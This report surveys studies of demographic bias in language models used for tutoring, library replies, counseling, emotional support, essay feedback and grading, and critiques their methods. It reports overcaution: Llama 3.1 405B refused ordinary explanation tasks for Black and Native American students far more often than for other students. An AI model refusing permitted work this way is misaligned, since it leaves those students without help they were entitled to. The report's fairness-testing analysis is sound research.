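The direction of a gap may depend on the task. GPT-4o gave disabled students harder texts than able-bodied students when it chose among news stories, but simpler explanations when it wrote them itself. Results from testing a tool that retrieves lessons are therefore poor evidence of how a tool that writes lessons treats different students.

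Some differences would not show up in a measure of grade level. GPT-4o explained exchange rates to a low-income student with an example of friends trading apples and oranges, but assumed that a high-income student might be involved in international business. All the models often answered Hispanic students in Spanish, even though the prompt was in English.

In the choosing task, Llama 3.1 405B refused to pick any explanation more than 90% of the time for students labeled Black or Native American, and less than 20% of the time for everyone else. Weissburg and colleagues removed these refusals before calculating bias, so the scores leave out the worst treatment. A school would want to see the refusals first, since those students would have received no explanation.

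### Students with several disadvantages

In *Compounding Disadvantage*, Gupta, Patil and colleagues (2026) gave each student profile seven or eight traits. All profiles listed college, home area, gender, income and disability. The Indian ones also listed caste category, language of schooling and exam board, and the American ones added race and type of school. The researchers sampled 100 of the roughly 5,000 possible combinations per country. Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 2.5 32B) then explained math problems and questions from the entrance exam for India's engineering colleges. The prompt again asked for an explanation suited to the student's background but included no grades or earlier work.

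The table gives some of the average grade levels for the exam questions:

| Model and country | Comparison | Grade levels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B, US | High or low income | 12.86 / 11.28 | 1.58 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, US | Ivy League or community college | 12.49 / 11.36 | 1.13 |
| GPT-4o-mini, US | Able-bodied or disabled | 11.57 / 10.70 | 0.87 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, India | Schooled in English or in Hindi or a regional language | 12.12 / 11.49 | 0.63 |
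| GPT-4o-mini, India | High or low income | 11.11 / 10.68 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o, India | Big city or rural area | 11.40 / 11.18 | 0.22 |

After correction for multiple testing, 146 of 925 comparisons were significant, 34 of them involving income. The pattern had exceptions. GPT-OSS 20B showed a significant income gap only for Indian students on the math problems, and it wrote slightly harder explanations for disabled students. Caste and race mostly made no significant difference, but GPT-4o wrote its hardest math explanations for students from the Other Backward Classes, an official category of disadvantaged castes.

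Gupta and colleagues' list of the highest-scoring profiles includes several Indian students schooled in Hindi or a regional language. This contradicts their claim that the most complex tenth of explanations for Indian students on the math problems all went to students schooled in English.

#### How much is a grade level?

Readability formulas look only at the surface of a text. One of the three in both studies, the Flesch–Kincaid Grade Level, is

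grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

Adding about 2.6 words per sentence raises the readability score by a whole grade, whatever the words mean. Readability formulas are even less reliable when the text contains equations. GPT-4o-mini's explanations of the same 21 math problems for American students scored anywhere from grade 1 to grade 32. Averages over thousands of explanations can still reveal a consistent difference, but a gap of half a grade may only reflect slightly shorter sentences.

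Gupta and colleagues give an example in which a student must find the phase angle of a circuit with a lamp and a capacitor in series on a 200-volt alternating supply, with 100 volts across the lamp. For a high-income man at one of the Indian Institutes of Technology (IITs), the country's elite engineering colleges, Qwen wrote an explanation at grade 18.7 that reached the last step. For a disabled, low-income man at a state college, it wrote one at grade 8.4 that used most of its 512 tokens on basic concepts and broke off before the end. The ten-grade gap is far larger than the averages in the table, but the unfinished solution, which the formulas don't measure, matters more to the student than the shorter sentences.

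Both explanations, including the harder-to-read one given to the more privileged student, also contain the same mistake. They subtract 100 from 200 and conclude that the capacitor has 100 volts across it. The correct figure is about 173, because the two voltages peak at different moments and so don't simply add up to 200.

#### Do disadvantages multiply?

Gupta and colleagues report a gap of 2.55 grade levels between explanations for the most privileged and most marginalized profiles, and argue that disadvantages compound. If low income and disability each lowered an explanation by half a grade level, for example, they would compound only if a student with both got an explanation more than one grade level lower, which is the sum of the two separate effects.

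Some of the evidence suggests that the effects of income and college compound. In one comparison, explanations given to high-income students at an IIT were 1.15 grades harder than those given to low-income students at a state college. In GPT-4o-mini's main results, income made a difference of 0.43 grades and college about a third of a grade, for a total of roughly 0.8. However, these figures come from different parts of the study.

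The other evidence is weaker. The variance of the grade levels rose from 3.77 to 5.31 as the researchers added traits to the profiles, but it would also rise if each trait's effect simply added to the others. The gap between disabled and other students was largest in the Scheduled Tribes (1.06 grades) and smallest in the Scheduled Castes (0.54), though both are among India's most disadvantaged groups. The difference between the two most extreme of the many profiles will be partly due to chance.

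It is therefore fairly clear that disadvantages add up, but not that one makes the effect of another larger. A tester can check this by using the same problems for all four combinations of two traits, such as low or high income with or without a disability, and seeing whether the income gap is larger among disabled students. The American sample was too unbalanced for many such comparisons, because 83 of the 100 students were rural and 66 attended Ivy League universities.

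### Questions to a library

The results look much better for routine inquiries. In *Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models in Academic Library Reference Services*, Wang, Bradley and colleagues (2025) had six models answer emails to a university library: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and three small open models. Each email asked for a city's population in 1963 and 1993, the origin of a sports team's name, or articles on a special collection. Each ended with an invented name and a line stating the sender's role, such as undergraduate, professor or outside user.

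Instead of choosing an outcome in advance, Wang and colleagues trained three types of classifier to guess the sender's group from the words in the reply. They used about 2,500 replies per model (1,976 for Gemini). If a model writes to everyone in the same way, the classifiers can do no better than chance.

| What the classifiers guessed | Chance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Race or ethnicity (six groups) | 16.7% | One significant result: 18.6% for Llama 3.1 8B |
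| Sex | 50% | One significant result: 55% for Llama 3.1 8B |
| Role (six groups) | 16.7% | Above chance for every model; up to 54% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet |

The models adapted to the sender's role, for example by using the word "research" more often with professors than with undergraduates. Some adaptation is reasonable, since an outside user may need different directions than a student does. But word counts can't show whether the outside user also got a less useful answer.

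#### Could the study have found a small gap?

The method could miss even an 18-point difference in the use of a single common word. In the one significant sex difference, Llama began 66.2% of its replies to women with "dear", compared with 48.4% of its replies to men. Guessing "woman" whenever the word appeared and "man" otherwise would be right 58.9% of the time (the average of 66.2% and 51.6%). The best classifier was right only 55% of the time, and the other two scored about 52%, which was not significant.

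Counting one feature chosen in advance, such as referrals to a librarian, would have been more sensitive. With 1,250 replies to each sex, it would have had an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 6 percentage points. Classifiers are useful for finding differences that nobody thought to look for, but a tester should not rely on them to rule out a difference that matters.

The race result is weaker still, because only the surname indicated race. Wang and colleagues drew first names without regard to race, and they could give a Black sender any surname that at least some Black Americans have. Many of these surnames are also common among White Americans. In the study of identity cues described earlier, GPT-5.2 identified only a minority of users as Black even from full names typical of Black Americans. The library models may have treated all races equally, or they may often have failed to infer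 the sender's race.

The study also did not check whether the answers were correct, even though a city's population in 1993 is easy to look up. According to Wang and colleagues, an earlier audit of human librarians found that people with African American or Arab-sounding names got less complete and less courteous replies. A comparable test of models would also score completeness and courtesy.

### Advice on courses and colleges

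A student who gets poor advice can miss out on a place on a course. *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.2, in the role of an experienced school counselor. Each model read a description of a student and chose one of four answers, for example rating the student's likely future from service work (1) to a professional career (4). The 243,000 answers covered 14 sociodemographic labels and a version that said only "a student". This tests third-person fairness, since the student doesn't write the request.

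When the description contained only a label, low-income students scored 0.59 points below the unlabeled student on plans after graduation, and affluent students scored 0.39 points above. The two groups were almost a full point apart on a scale from 1 to 4.

The gaps were much smaller when the researchers gave the models more information about the student. The average gap from the unlabeled student, ignoring direction, was 0.19 points with vague descriptions and 0.07 with concrete grades and attendance. For income labels, it fell from 0.31 with no other information to 0.08 with average grades. The models apparently used the label to infer missing information about the student.

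Concrete information did not help with every model or every question. DeepSeek Reasoner still rated labeled students 0.29 points higher than the unlabeled one when all had the same average grades. Models attributed poor results to a lack of effort more for immigrant students than for the unlabeled student when given vague praise, but less when given average grades. GPT-5.2 was the least biased overall, with a significant difference for only 1 of the 14 labels.

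When a student's description was vague and negative, nearly every labeled group was rated higher than the unlabeled student. This could harm students, because a counselor who overrates a struggling student may not arrange the tutoring that student needs.

*Where Should I Study?* (2025) reports that the universities Mistral suggested to lower-class students scored 41% lower on reputation than those it suggested to upper-class students. Cost matters, so the list should include cheaper universities. But many universities offer scholarships, and students can't apply for scholarships they never hear about. A tester should measure the list's average reputation and also check whether the reply includes ambitious options and mentions financial aid.

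*Bias-Aware AI Chatbot for Engineering Advising at the University of Maryland* (2025) summarizes a 2024 audit in which ChatGPT was more likely to recommend science and technology majors to Hispanic and Asian students than to Black or White students with identical academic profiles. Claude recommended colleges with lower admission test scores and salaries to Black students.

### Emotional support

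Students also turn to chatbots when they are distressed. Recent studies of identity and emotional support from chatbots cover users in general, but they suggest what a student service should test.

Goel, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) collected social media posts about suicidal thoughts, self-harm or loneliness for *CompAIssionate Other*. They added an opening sentence to each post that identified the writer as, for example, gay, Muslim, White or disabled, and used "student" and "teacher" as neutral comparisons. Across six models, the safety of responses differed little between writers from majority and marginalized groups. The models were about as likely to recognize a risk of suicide and provide a crisis line for both groups.

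The replies differed more in how they explained the distress. Several models more often attributed it to hardship connected with the writer's identity when that identity was marginalized, even though the writer had not made that connection. For example, a gay student who is failing chemistry might get a kind reply about coping with prejudice. *How Does LGBTQIA+ Identity Affect LLM Behavior?* (Callihoo, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with 50 real counseling questions. Responses contained more unsupported assumptions when the question described the writer as LGBTQIA+ than when it described the writer as straight or gave no identity.

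A tester should therefore score safety and explanation separately. A judge needs to know the writer's identity to tell whether a reply makes assumptions about it, but can check for a crisis line without that information. Tests should also cover age and culture. *Are LLMs Empathetic to All?* (2025) tested four models with 315 simulated users who differed in age, culture and gender, and found that some groups received more consistent or favorable empathy than others.

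### Simpler or shallower?

Short sentences and everyday examples can help any learner, and a beginner needs definitions that an expert would skip. Weissburg and colleagues point out that overestimating students can harm their learning as much as underestimating them. A simpler explanation limits students' progress when it leaves out what they need to go further, such as the general rule, a harder case or the end of the solution.

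Testers therefore need to measure language and content separately. A readability formula is enough to measure the language. For the content, a teacher can list ten points that a full explanation should cover, and raters who don't know which group each explanation was written for can count how many it includes. If two groups get different wording but the same points, the model has adapted its language without lowering quality.

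Students who know less may still need fewer points at first, so the test also has to hold demonstrated ability constant. The tester gives the model evidence of what the student can do, such as a quiz score or a worked attempt, and combines each piece of evidence with each label. In this invented example, the numbers are points covered out of ten:

| Label | Scored 9 out of 10 on a quiz | Scored 4 out of 10 |
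|---|---|---|
| High income | 9.0 | 6.0 |
| Low income | 7.5 | 5.9 |

Differences along a row are ordinary personalization to what the student knows, but differences down a column are unjustified because the students have shown the same ability. Here the strong low-income student loses 1.5 points and the weak one almost nothing, which the average gap of 0.8 would hide. The model is therefore holding back the most capable low-income students.

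The tester should also include a version with no evidence of the student's ability. If a gap appears only in that version, the model is using the label in place of the missing information, and the service can largely fix the problem by asking students what they know.

Gupta and colleagues' data contain a rough version of this test. IIT students have all passed the exam that the engineering questions came from, so they have shown they can handle such material. Yet the explanations they received averaged a grade level of 11.4 for able-bodied students and 10.7 for disabled students. Some disabilities might justify plainer wording, but the model had no information about which disability a student had.

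#### Measuring learning

All these studies analyze what models write. Finding out whether students learn less from the simpler explanations would require testing real students. A school could test everyone on a topic, randomly assign half to a tutor that is given their profile and half to the same tutor without it, and test them again afterward. If the profile limits how much low-income students learn, those whose tutor doesn't have it should improve more.

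Such a trial has to be large. Detecting an overall effect of 0.2 standard deviations with 80% probability takes about 390 students per version (2 × (2.80 / 0.2)²). Detecting a 0.2 difference between the effect on low-income students and the effect on other students takes about four times as many, 3,100 in total, even if the two groups are the same size. Both numbers fall by half if the first test predicts half of the variation in final scores.

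## Written feedback on student work

Scores are easier to compare than comments because they have a unit and an order. If a comment changes from "add an example here" to "check your verb tenses", both versions may be correct, and a tester has to decide what good feedback should contain before calling either one worse. Comments also vary a lot from run to run. A model given the same essay twice may comment on different sentences, and even when it makes the same point, it will word it differently.

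Testers therefore turn comments into numbers, either by counting words or by measuring how far apart comments are in meaning.

### Comparing word frequencies

Dividing a word's frequency in comments on labeled essays by its frequency in the other comments can mislead when the word is rare. If "apostrophe" appears four times with the label and never without it, the ratio is infinite, even though all four uses might come from comments on one essay.

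Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn proposed a remedy in 2008, which *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (2025) applies to model-written stories. It adds a prior, the word's count in a larger background text, to both counts before comparing them:

δ = ln[(f₁ + α) / (n₁ + α₀ − f₁ − α)] − ln[(f₂ + α) / (n₂ + α₀ − f₂ − α)]

Here f₁ and f₂ are the word's counts in the two sets of comments, n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the sets in words, α is the word's count in the background text, and α₀ is the length of that text. Each fraction is the odds of the word, its occurrences divided by those of all other words, so δ is zero when the word is equally common in both sets. Dividing δ by its approximate standard error gives a z-score:

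z = δ / √[1/(f₁ + α) + 1/(f₂ + α)]

A z-score above 1.96 or below -1.96 is significant at the 5% level. *InsideOut* (2025) uses the same kind of z-score but with a simpler ratio of the two counts, which ignores the length of each set. If the labeled comments are longer, this ratio makes nearly every word look typical of them.

In this invented example, a model writes 10,000 words of comments with the student labeled an English learner and 10,000 words without the label. The background text combines both sets.

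| Word | With label | Without label | δ | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grammar | 120 | 60 | 0.23 | 2.60 |
| evidence | 50 | 110 | −0.25 | −2.75 |
| sentence | 310 | 300 | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| apostrophe | 4 | 0 | 0.69 | 1.13 |

For "grammar", the prior adds 180 to each count, making them 300 and 240. The odds are then 300/29,700 and 240/29,760, which gives a δ of 0.225. The standard error is √(1/300 + 1/240), or 0.087, and z is 2.60. "Apostrophe" has the largest δ in the table, but it occurs only four times, too few for the difference to be significant. A prior this large makes the test conservative, and without it the z-score for "grammar" would be 4.4.

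The formula treats every word as separate evidence, so if a model writes "grammar" five times about one essay, this counts as five pieces of evidence for a tendency. Resampling whole essays with a bootstrap corrects this. Because the vocabulary is large, some words will also pass the threshold by chance, about 100 of 2,000 with a weak prior. The formula also counts "your grammar is excellent" the same as "check your grammar", so someone has to read the comments as well.

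### Comparing meanings

An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of the difference between two lists is cosine distance, which treats each list as an arrow and equals one minus the cosine of the angle between the arrows. It is zero when the arrows point the same way.

Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, use embeddings in a permutation test, which works as follows:

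1. Collect several responses to each version of the prompt and embed them.
2. Measure how much farther apart responses to different versions are than responses to the same version.
3. Put all the responses in one pile, split it at random into two sets of the original size, and measure again. Repeat this B times.
4. Calculate the p-value as (1 + the number of random splits with a result at least as large as the real one) / (1 + B).

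For the second step, a tester can use the excess difference defined earlier. The energy distance in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) is essentially twice that difference. Rauba and colleagues instead compare the two sets of similarities using Jensen–Shannon divergence.

As a small example, suppose each embedding is a single number from 0 (all about grammar) to 10 (all about argument). Four comments on an unlabeled essay score 6, 7, 8 and 9, and four on the labeled version score 2, 3, 4 and 5. Comments from different versions are 4 points apart on average, and comments from the same version 1.67, so the excess difference is 2.33. Eight comments can be split into two sets of four in 70 ways. Only the real split and the same split with the versions reversed give an excess of 2.33 or more, so the p-value is 2/70, or 0.029. Swapping the 5 and the 6 would raise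 it to 4/70, or 0.057.

With many essays, the tester should shuffle comments only within each essay, because comments on different essays differ anyway. Each version of an essay needs at least two comments, because swapping a single pair leaves the distance between them unchanged and the test can't detect a difference.

A small p-value means the comments differ in a way the embedding model picks up. It doesn't show which comments are better, or whether they differ in their advice or only in a quoted "she". As with scores, a large p-value does not show that the two sets are the same.

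### What labels did to comments on 600 essays

Tan and colleagues used word frequencies in the study of eighth-grade essays described at the start of this report. Half the essays were letters to a principal about compulsory community service, and half argued that the "Face on Mars" is a natural landform. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B each commented on every essay 13 times: once with no description of the student, eight times with one of the labels in the table below, and four times with a contrasting label (White, male, high-achieving or motivated). This produced 31,200 sets of comments.

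For each of the eight labels, Tan and colleagues found the words that distinguished its comments from those with the contrasting label, or from those with no label if there was no contrast. They kept words that were significant for more than one model and took the 20 with the highest z-scores. This method, Marked Words, comes from *Marked Personas* (2023) and is named for the idea that people "mark", or name, whatever departs from an unstated norm. Tan and colleagues then measured what share of the words in the comments came from each list, excluding common words and words about the essay topic.

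| Label | Share with no label | Increase with label | Relative increase | Some of the marked words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English learner | 4.9% | 3.8 points | 78% | verb, tense, vocabulary |
| Learning disability | 3.3% | 3.3 points | 102% | simpler, shorter, let's |
| Black | 1.0% | 1.9 points | 180% | powerful, our, systemic |
| Hispanic | 1.7% | 2.0 points | 118% | English, cultural, family |
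| Asian | 2.4% | 1.4 points | 59% | respect, academic, polished |
| Female | 6.1% | 0.6 points | 9% | love, empathy, wonderful |
| Low-achieving | 10.6% | 2.4 points | 22% | spelling, error, unclear |
| Unmotivated | 5.8% | 4.3 points | 73% | let's, great, interesting |

The labels changed the comments in two main ways. Students labeled as English learners, Hispanic or low-achieving got more correction of their language. Words such as "evidence", "counterargument" and "reasoning" also became less common in comments to students labeled as English learners or Hispanic. Students labeled as Black, female or unmotivated got more praise and warmth. Comments to students labeled as Black used "great" and "excellent" more often than comments to students labeled as White, and used "unclear", "evidence" and "claim" less often.

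In Tan and colleagues' word list, "spelling", "grammar" and "correct" were all less common in comments to Black students than in comments to White students. This is evidence against their claim that the models assumed Black students had limited English. Black students seem to have received less criticism of every kind.

The models also explained the same mistake differently to different students. When a student wrote "i" for "I", GPT-4o told an English learner that capitalizing it was an important rule of English grammar, but told an Asian student that it would "show self-respect". Some comments supplied opinions for the student. Llama 3.3 70B suggested that an Asian student draw on a "cultural perspective" to argue that community service takes time from academic work. GPT-3.5 Turbo told a girl that volunteering could benefit "girls like us".

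Without a label, the models' comments were more like those for weak students than those for strong ones. Words from the low-achieving list made up 10.6% of these comments, compared with 13.0% for students labeled below standard and 6.4% for students labeled as exceeding it. Tan told The Hechinger Report that the default feedback was rather discouraging and focused on corrections.

Names had smaller and less consistent effects than labels. When Tan and colleagues replaced the labels with names such as Lakisha, Juan and Emily, Black names still raised the share of words from the Black list. Non-White or non-male names slightly raised the shares for learning disability and lack of motivation.

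### Testing the result

The main weakness is that Tan and colleagues picked the marked words from the same comments in which they counted them, so part of the measured increase comes from the selection itself. Suppose a label has no effect and each of 2,000 words appears about 900 times with it and 900 times without. By chance, the difference between a word's two counts will have a standard deviation of about 42. The 20 words with the largest increases under the label will average about 113 extra occurrences, so they will seem 13% more common with it. For rarer words, the percentage is larger.

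This kind of chance is unlikely to explain increases of 78% or 180%, especially since each word had to be significant for more than one model. It could explain much of the 9% increase for female students. The large figures are also inflated, because choosing the words whose use increased most tends to select ones that increased partly by luck. A tester can avoid this by choosing the words from half the essays and counting them in the other half.

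Tan and colleagues compared separate word lists for the two essay topics, and their results suggest that the figures for race and gender would fall most. For learning needs and motivation, 63% to 72% of the top words were the same for both topics. For race and gender, only 24% to 38% were, although many of the others were near-synonyms. The names test does not have this weakness, because it counted the words in new comments. Its effects may therefore be smaller both because the cue was weaker and because the count was fairer.

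The 180% figure also depends on comparing students labeled Black with students given no racial label. Calling the student White also raised the share of words from the Black list, by 0.35 percentage points. The way the list was selected can't explain this rise, because it favored words that happened to be rare in comments to White students. Mentioning race at all seems to prompt some talk of identity. It is fairer to compare Black students with White students, and the share is still about twice as high for Black students, at 2.9% versus 1.4%.

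English learners and students with learning disabilities had no such contrast, so some of their increase may come from adding any sentence about the student. Some may also come from the model repeating words in the prompt, since "English" and "language" are on the English learner list and in the label. Repetition can't explain "verb", "tense" and "plural", which are on the list but not in the label.

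Shares of words also can't show whether criticism disappeared or was only diluted. If a model makes the same five criticisms but adds three sentences of praise, critical words become a smaller share of the comments, although the student still gets every criticism. Sorting the comments by kind and counting them would show which happened. Almousa, Peyghambari Oskoui and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Feedback Focus and Pedagogical Adaptivity in LLM-Generated Feedback on Student Writing*, used seven kinds, including mistakes, praise, the requirements of the assignment, and requests for more detail. Two people who sorted the same comments agreed well (a kappa of 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and Gemini 2.0 Flash agreed with people about equally well.

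The four models are now old, but Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues (2026), in *EduFair-Bench*, also found larger gaps by language and immigration than by gender or income when they tested five tutors, including GPT-5-mini. The labels were also unusually explicit. The Hechinger Report notes that teachers are unlikely to type in a student's race, but learning platforms already store details such as language status and past achievement, and may pass them to a model.

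Nobody measured whether students wrote better or worse after reading the comments. More praise might encourage them, but *Evaluation of Large Language Models' educational feedback in Higher Education* (2026) cites research in which praise also lowered motivation, mainly when it addressed personal traits instead of effort or the learning process.

The study shows that a single sentence about the student changed what these models commented on, even when the essay was the same. The evidence is strongest for the shift from argument to grammar in feedback to English learners, because the words are specific and the lists fairly stable. There is also good evidence that racial labels prompt comments about race and culture. The exact percentages, the effects of names and any harm to learning remain uncertain.

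### Gender in the essay and in the prompt

*Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics* (Du, Borchers and Cukurova, 2026) used embeddings to study gender. The researchers tested six models on 600 school essays that contained gendered words. The models were GPT-5 mini, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1, a smaller DeepSeek model built on Qwen, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3 8B.

In the first experiment, they changed the essays and told the models nothing about the writer. They used a list of 192 word pairs to replace male words with female ones in 300 essays and female words with male ones in the other 300. In the second, they kept the essays unchanged and described the writer as John from an all-boys school, Emily from an all-girls school, or Alex from a mixed school. The table gives standardized effect sizes based on cosine distance.

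| Model | Male words made female | Female words made male | John or Emily |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.26 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.62 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen | 0.28 | −0.03 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.27 | 0.02 | 1.19 |

All the effects in the first column are significant, and none in the second are. Du and colleagues interpret this asymmetry as gender bias that everyday student writing can trigger. But the swapped words mostly describe people in the essay, not its author, so the first experiment doesn't show how models treat girls. The two columns also come from different essays, and some swaps may damage an essay more than others. One essay is about the Seagoing Cowboys, a real group of men who looked after livestock on ships to Europe after the Second World War. Changing their name to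 "Seagoing Cowgirls" changes their gender but also makes the essay less accurate.

The statistics also have problems. Du and colleagues collected only one set of comments per version, so they had to shuffle comments across all the essays rather than within each one. Comments on the same essay should be much closer together than shuffled pairs, but when they ran GPT-5 mini twice on unchanged essays, the average distance was 0.1610 for real pairs and 0.1612 for shuffled ones. The test therefore seems to have compared whole groups of comments instead of matched pairs.

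They also use this rerun to check for random variation and report its effect sizes as below 0.02, but their table lists −2.28 for GPT-5 mini and −1.81 for GPT-4o mini. The raw distances are more informative. Rerunning an unchanged essay shifted the average distance by at most 0.0003 from its shuffled value, while replacing male words with female ones shifted it by 0.0075 to 0.0107. The replacement therefore changed the comments by more than chance, but only slightly, since two comments on unchanged essays were typically 0.15 to 0.21 apart.

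In the second experiment, the cue does concern the student, but it also changes the type of school. If a model greets the student by name, its comments to John and Emily will have different embeddings even if the advice is identical. Replacing names and pronouns with a placeholder before embedding the comments would remove that difference.

#### Directive and autonomy-supporting comments

Du and colleagues also looked at how much choice the comments gave students. An autonomy-supporting comment offers an option ("you could explore..."), and a directive one gives an order ("you must..."). This matters because a comment that lets students do the work themselves also signals that the teacher thinks they can, as Scientific American's *Useful Feedback, More Than Praise, Helps Students Flourish* explains.

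According to Du and colleagues, male students got more autonomy support and female students got more orders. The differences in scores are much less striking than the examples they quote. GPT-4o mini's score for autonomy support was 28.0 for John, 27.1 for Emily and 25.5 for Alex, whose gender was unstated. John's and Emily's scores were closer to each other than either was to Alex's. The scores come from 50 samples taken from groups of comments already shown to differ, which raises the same selection problem as the marked words.

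The claim that models give girls more orders needs better evidence. Tan and colleagues' word lists even suggest the opposite, since "consider" and "may" were more common in comments to girls and "try" was more common in comments to boys. The only finding common to both studies is that comments to girls were warmer and more personal.

### Human teachers

Teachers also change their comments depending on who the student seems to be. Copur-Gencturk, Thacker and Cimpian had 963 American teachers comment on the same math work, shown with photographs of different students. The researchers also told half the teachers to emphasize their high standards and the student's potential to meet them. Evaristo (2026) announced the results for the University of Southern California in October 2026, in *New study finds that asking teachers to set high expectations*, and *What happens when teachers are asked to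 communicate high expectations?* (Pedro, 2026) describes the experiment in more detail.

| Share of comments that | Ordinary instruction | High-expectations instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Mention both strengths and weaknesses | 26.4% | 38.6% |
| Praise the student's math ability | 2.1% | 8.1% |
| Criticize the student's math ability | 0.5% | 2.7% |
| Criticize the student's effort | 0.5% | 2.8% |

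The instruction made comments more balanced, but it also led teachers to judge the student as well as the work. Criticism of ability increased for both White and Black girls. Criticism of effort increased significantly for every group except White boys. This exception is weak evidence of different treatment, because an increase can be significant in one group and not in another even if the two increases are almost the same size. Such comments are also rare.

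Earlier research reviewed by Tan and colleagues found that teachers, especially White teachers, praise minority students more and criticize them less, in part because they fear appearing racist. *Same Idea, Shifting Standards* (Garcia Coppersmith, Kleen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern from a randomized experiment on math teaching, in which teachers may give Black students more positive and substantive affirmation than White students for the same solution.

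Softer criticism may be a response to a real difficulty. Yeager et al. (2014), in *Breaking the cycle of mistrust*, argue that students who are unsure whether to trust a teacher may take criticism as a sign of bias and dismiss it. They tried to build trust so that students would act on the criticism. Their approach, known as "wise feedback", combines high standards with an assurance that the student can meet them. The instruction in the 2026 experiment was a version of this approach.

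The models' extra praise for Black students resembles a habit of human teachers, and Tan told The Hechinger Report that the models are picking up human biases. This is plausible, but her study didn't trace the models' comments to anything in their training. These studies also don't show whether models are more biased than teachers, because the teachers saw a photograph and commented on math, while the models read a label and commented on essays, and the researchers measured different things.

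A fair comparison would give teachers and models the same essays, instructions and cue about the student, preferably a name. Raters who know neither the cue nor who wrote the comments would count the same features in the teachers' and models' feedback, such as corrections, praise and points about the argument. Each teacher should see only one version of an essay, because a teacher who saw both would guess the purpose of the study.

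The comparison would also need many teachers. If the photographs in the 2026 experiment showed four groups equally often, each combination of group and instruction had about 120 teachers. Comparing two of these combinations would reliably detect only gaps of about 0.36 standard deviations or more (2.80 × √(2/120)). A model can comment on every version of every essay, so a gap in its comments is much easier to measure.

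### Adapting to need

Teachers have good reasons to want feedback that fits the student. Tan and colleagues cite surveys in which teachers asked for AI tools that respond to students' culture and identity, and many educators believe that acknowledging students' experiences makes them more engaged. Teachers may also know about needs that an essay doesn't show, for example that a student is practicing verb tenses this month, or has dyslexia and has agreed to leave spelling until the final draft.

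The reply is that the comments should depend on what the student wrote. In Tan and colleagues' study, changing the label did not change an essay's mistakes, so the label gave the model no new information about how many there were. The label "English language learner" also covers both beginners and students who are nearly fluent. Yet labels often affected the vocabulary of the comments about ten times as much as the essay's real score or the writer's real background did.

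Almousa and colleagues compared teacher comments on paragraphs by first-year university students with comments from six models. In the composition course, the teacher's focus changed from draft to draft: 11% of comments on first drafts and 24% on second drafts were about mistakes, while 85% of comments on final drafts were praise. The models were told which draft they were commenting on and were given the earlier feedback, but none changed its focus as much as the teacher did.

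The teacher also treated stronger and weaker writers differently. Weaker writers got more comments about what the assignment required (30%, against 18% for stronger writers) and less praise (27% against 42%). Comments about mistakes were about equally common for both (14% and 13%). This pattern differs from how the models in Tan and colleagues' study treated students labeled low-achieving. One instructor's comments can't settle what weaker writers need, but they show that more grammar correction is not the obvious answer.

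The two positions are compatible if the teacher tells the model what the student needs, such as "this student is working on verb tenses", instead of naming a group that might have that need. (The section on safeguards covers whether removing descriptions of students from prompts reduces the gaps.) To find out whether a model is responding to the errors or the English learner label, a tester can submit error-filled and nearly error-free essays, each with and without the label, and compare the results as in the earlier example that combined quiz scores with income labels.

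## Grades and scores

Calling a grader "accurate" could mean that it gives the same work the same grade every time, that it agrees with trained human markers, or that it makes the same errors for every group of students. A grader can be repeatable and agree well with markers overall, yet still give one group lower grades than another for equally good work.

### Measuring agreement

Exact agreement is the share of essays that get the same grade from the model and a human marker. It counts a small error the same as a large one, and chance can make it look high. If markers pass 80% of essays, a model that passes every essay agrees with them 80% of the time.

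Weighted kappa deals with both problems. The usual version, quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), is

QWK = 1 − (total squared difference) / (total squared difference expected by chance)

Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) measures how closely a model's grades agree with a marker's grades for the same essays. It compares the total of the squared differences between the two grades for each essay with the average total if the same grades were paired at random. A QWK of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a scale on which 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 is good and anything higher is very good.

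For example, Gayed (2026), in *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, had a version of Google's Gemma 3 score 12,100 essays from the TOEFL, an English test for university applicants. Gayed sorted the scores into the low, medium and high bands that human raters had used. The model's score fell in the raters' band for 9,413 essays (77.8% exact agreement), one band away for 2,685 and two bands away for 2. An error of two bands counts four times as much as an error of one band, so the total squared difference is 2,693. Pairing the bands at random would give about 9,048, so QWK is 1 − 2,693/9,048, or 0.70.

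The intraclass correlation (ICC) suits repeated grades on a fine scale. In its simplest form,

ICC = variance between essays / (variance between essays + variance between repeated grades)

If essays differ with a standard deviation of 10 points and repeated grades of the same essay have a standard deviation of 4, the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is 100/116, or 0.86. Ordinary correlation doesn't measure agreement, because a model that scores every essay 10 points below the markers' grade still correlates perfectly with their grades.

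None of these figures reveals whether one group's errors are mostly in its favor and another's mostly against it. In this invented example, a model grades 1,000 essays:

| | Group A | Group B | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Same grade as the marker | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| One grade too high | 10% | 0% | 9% |
| One grade too low | 10% | 20% | 11% |
| Average error, in grades | 0 | −0.20 | −0.02 |

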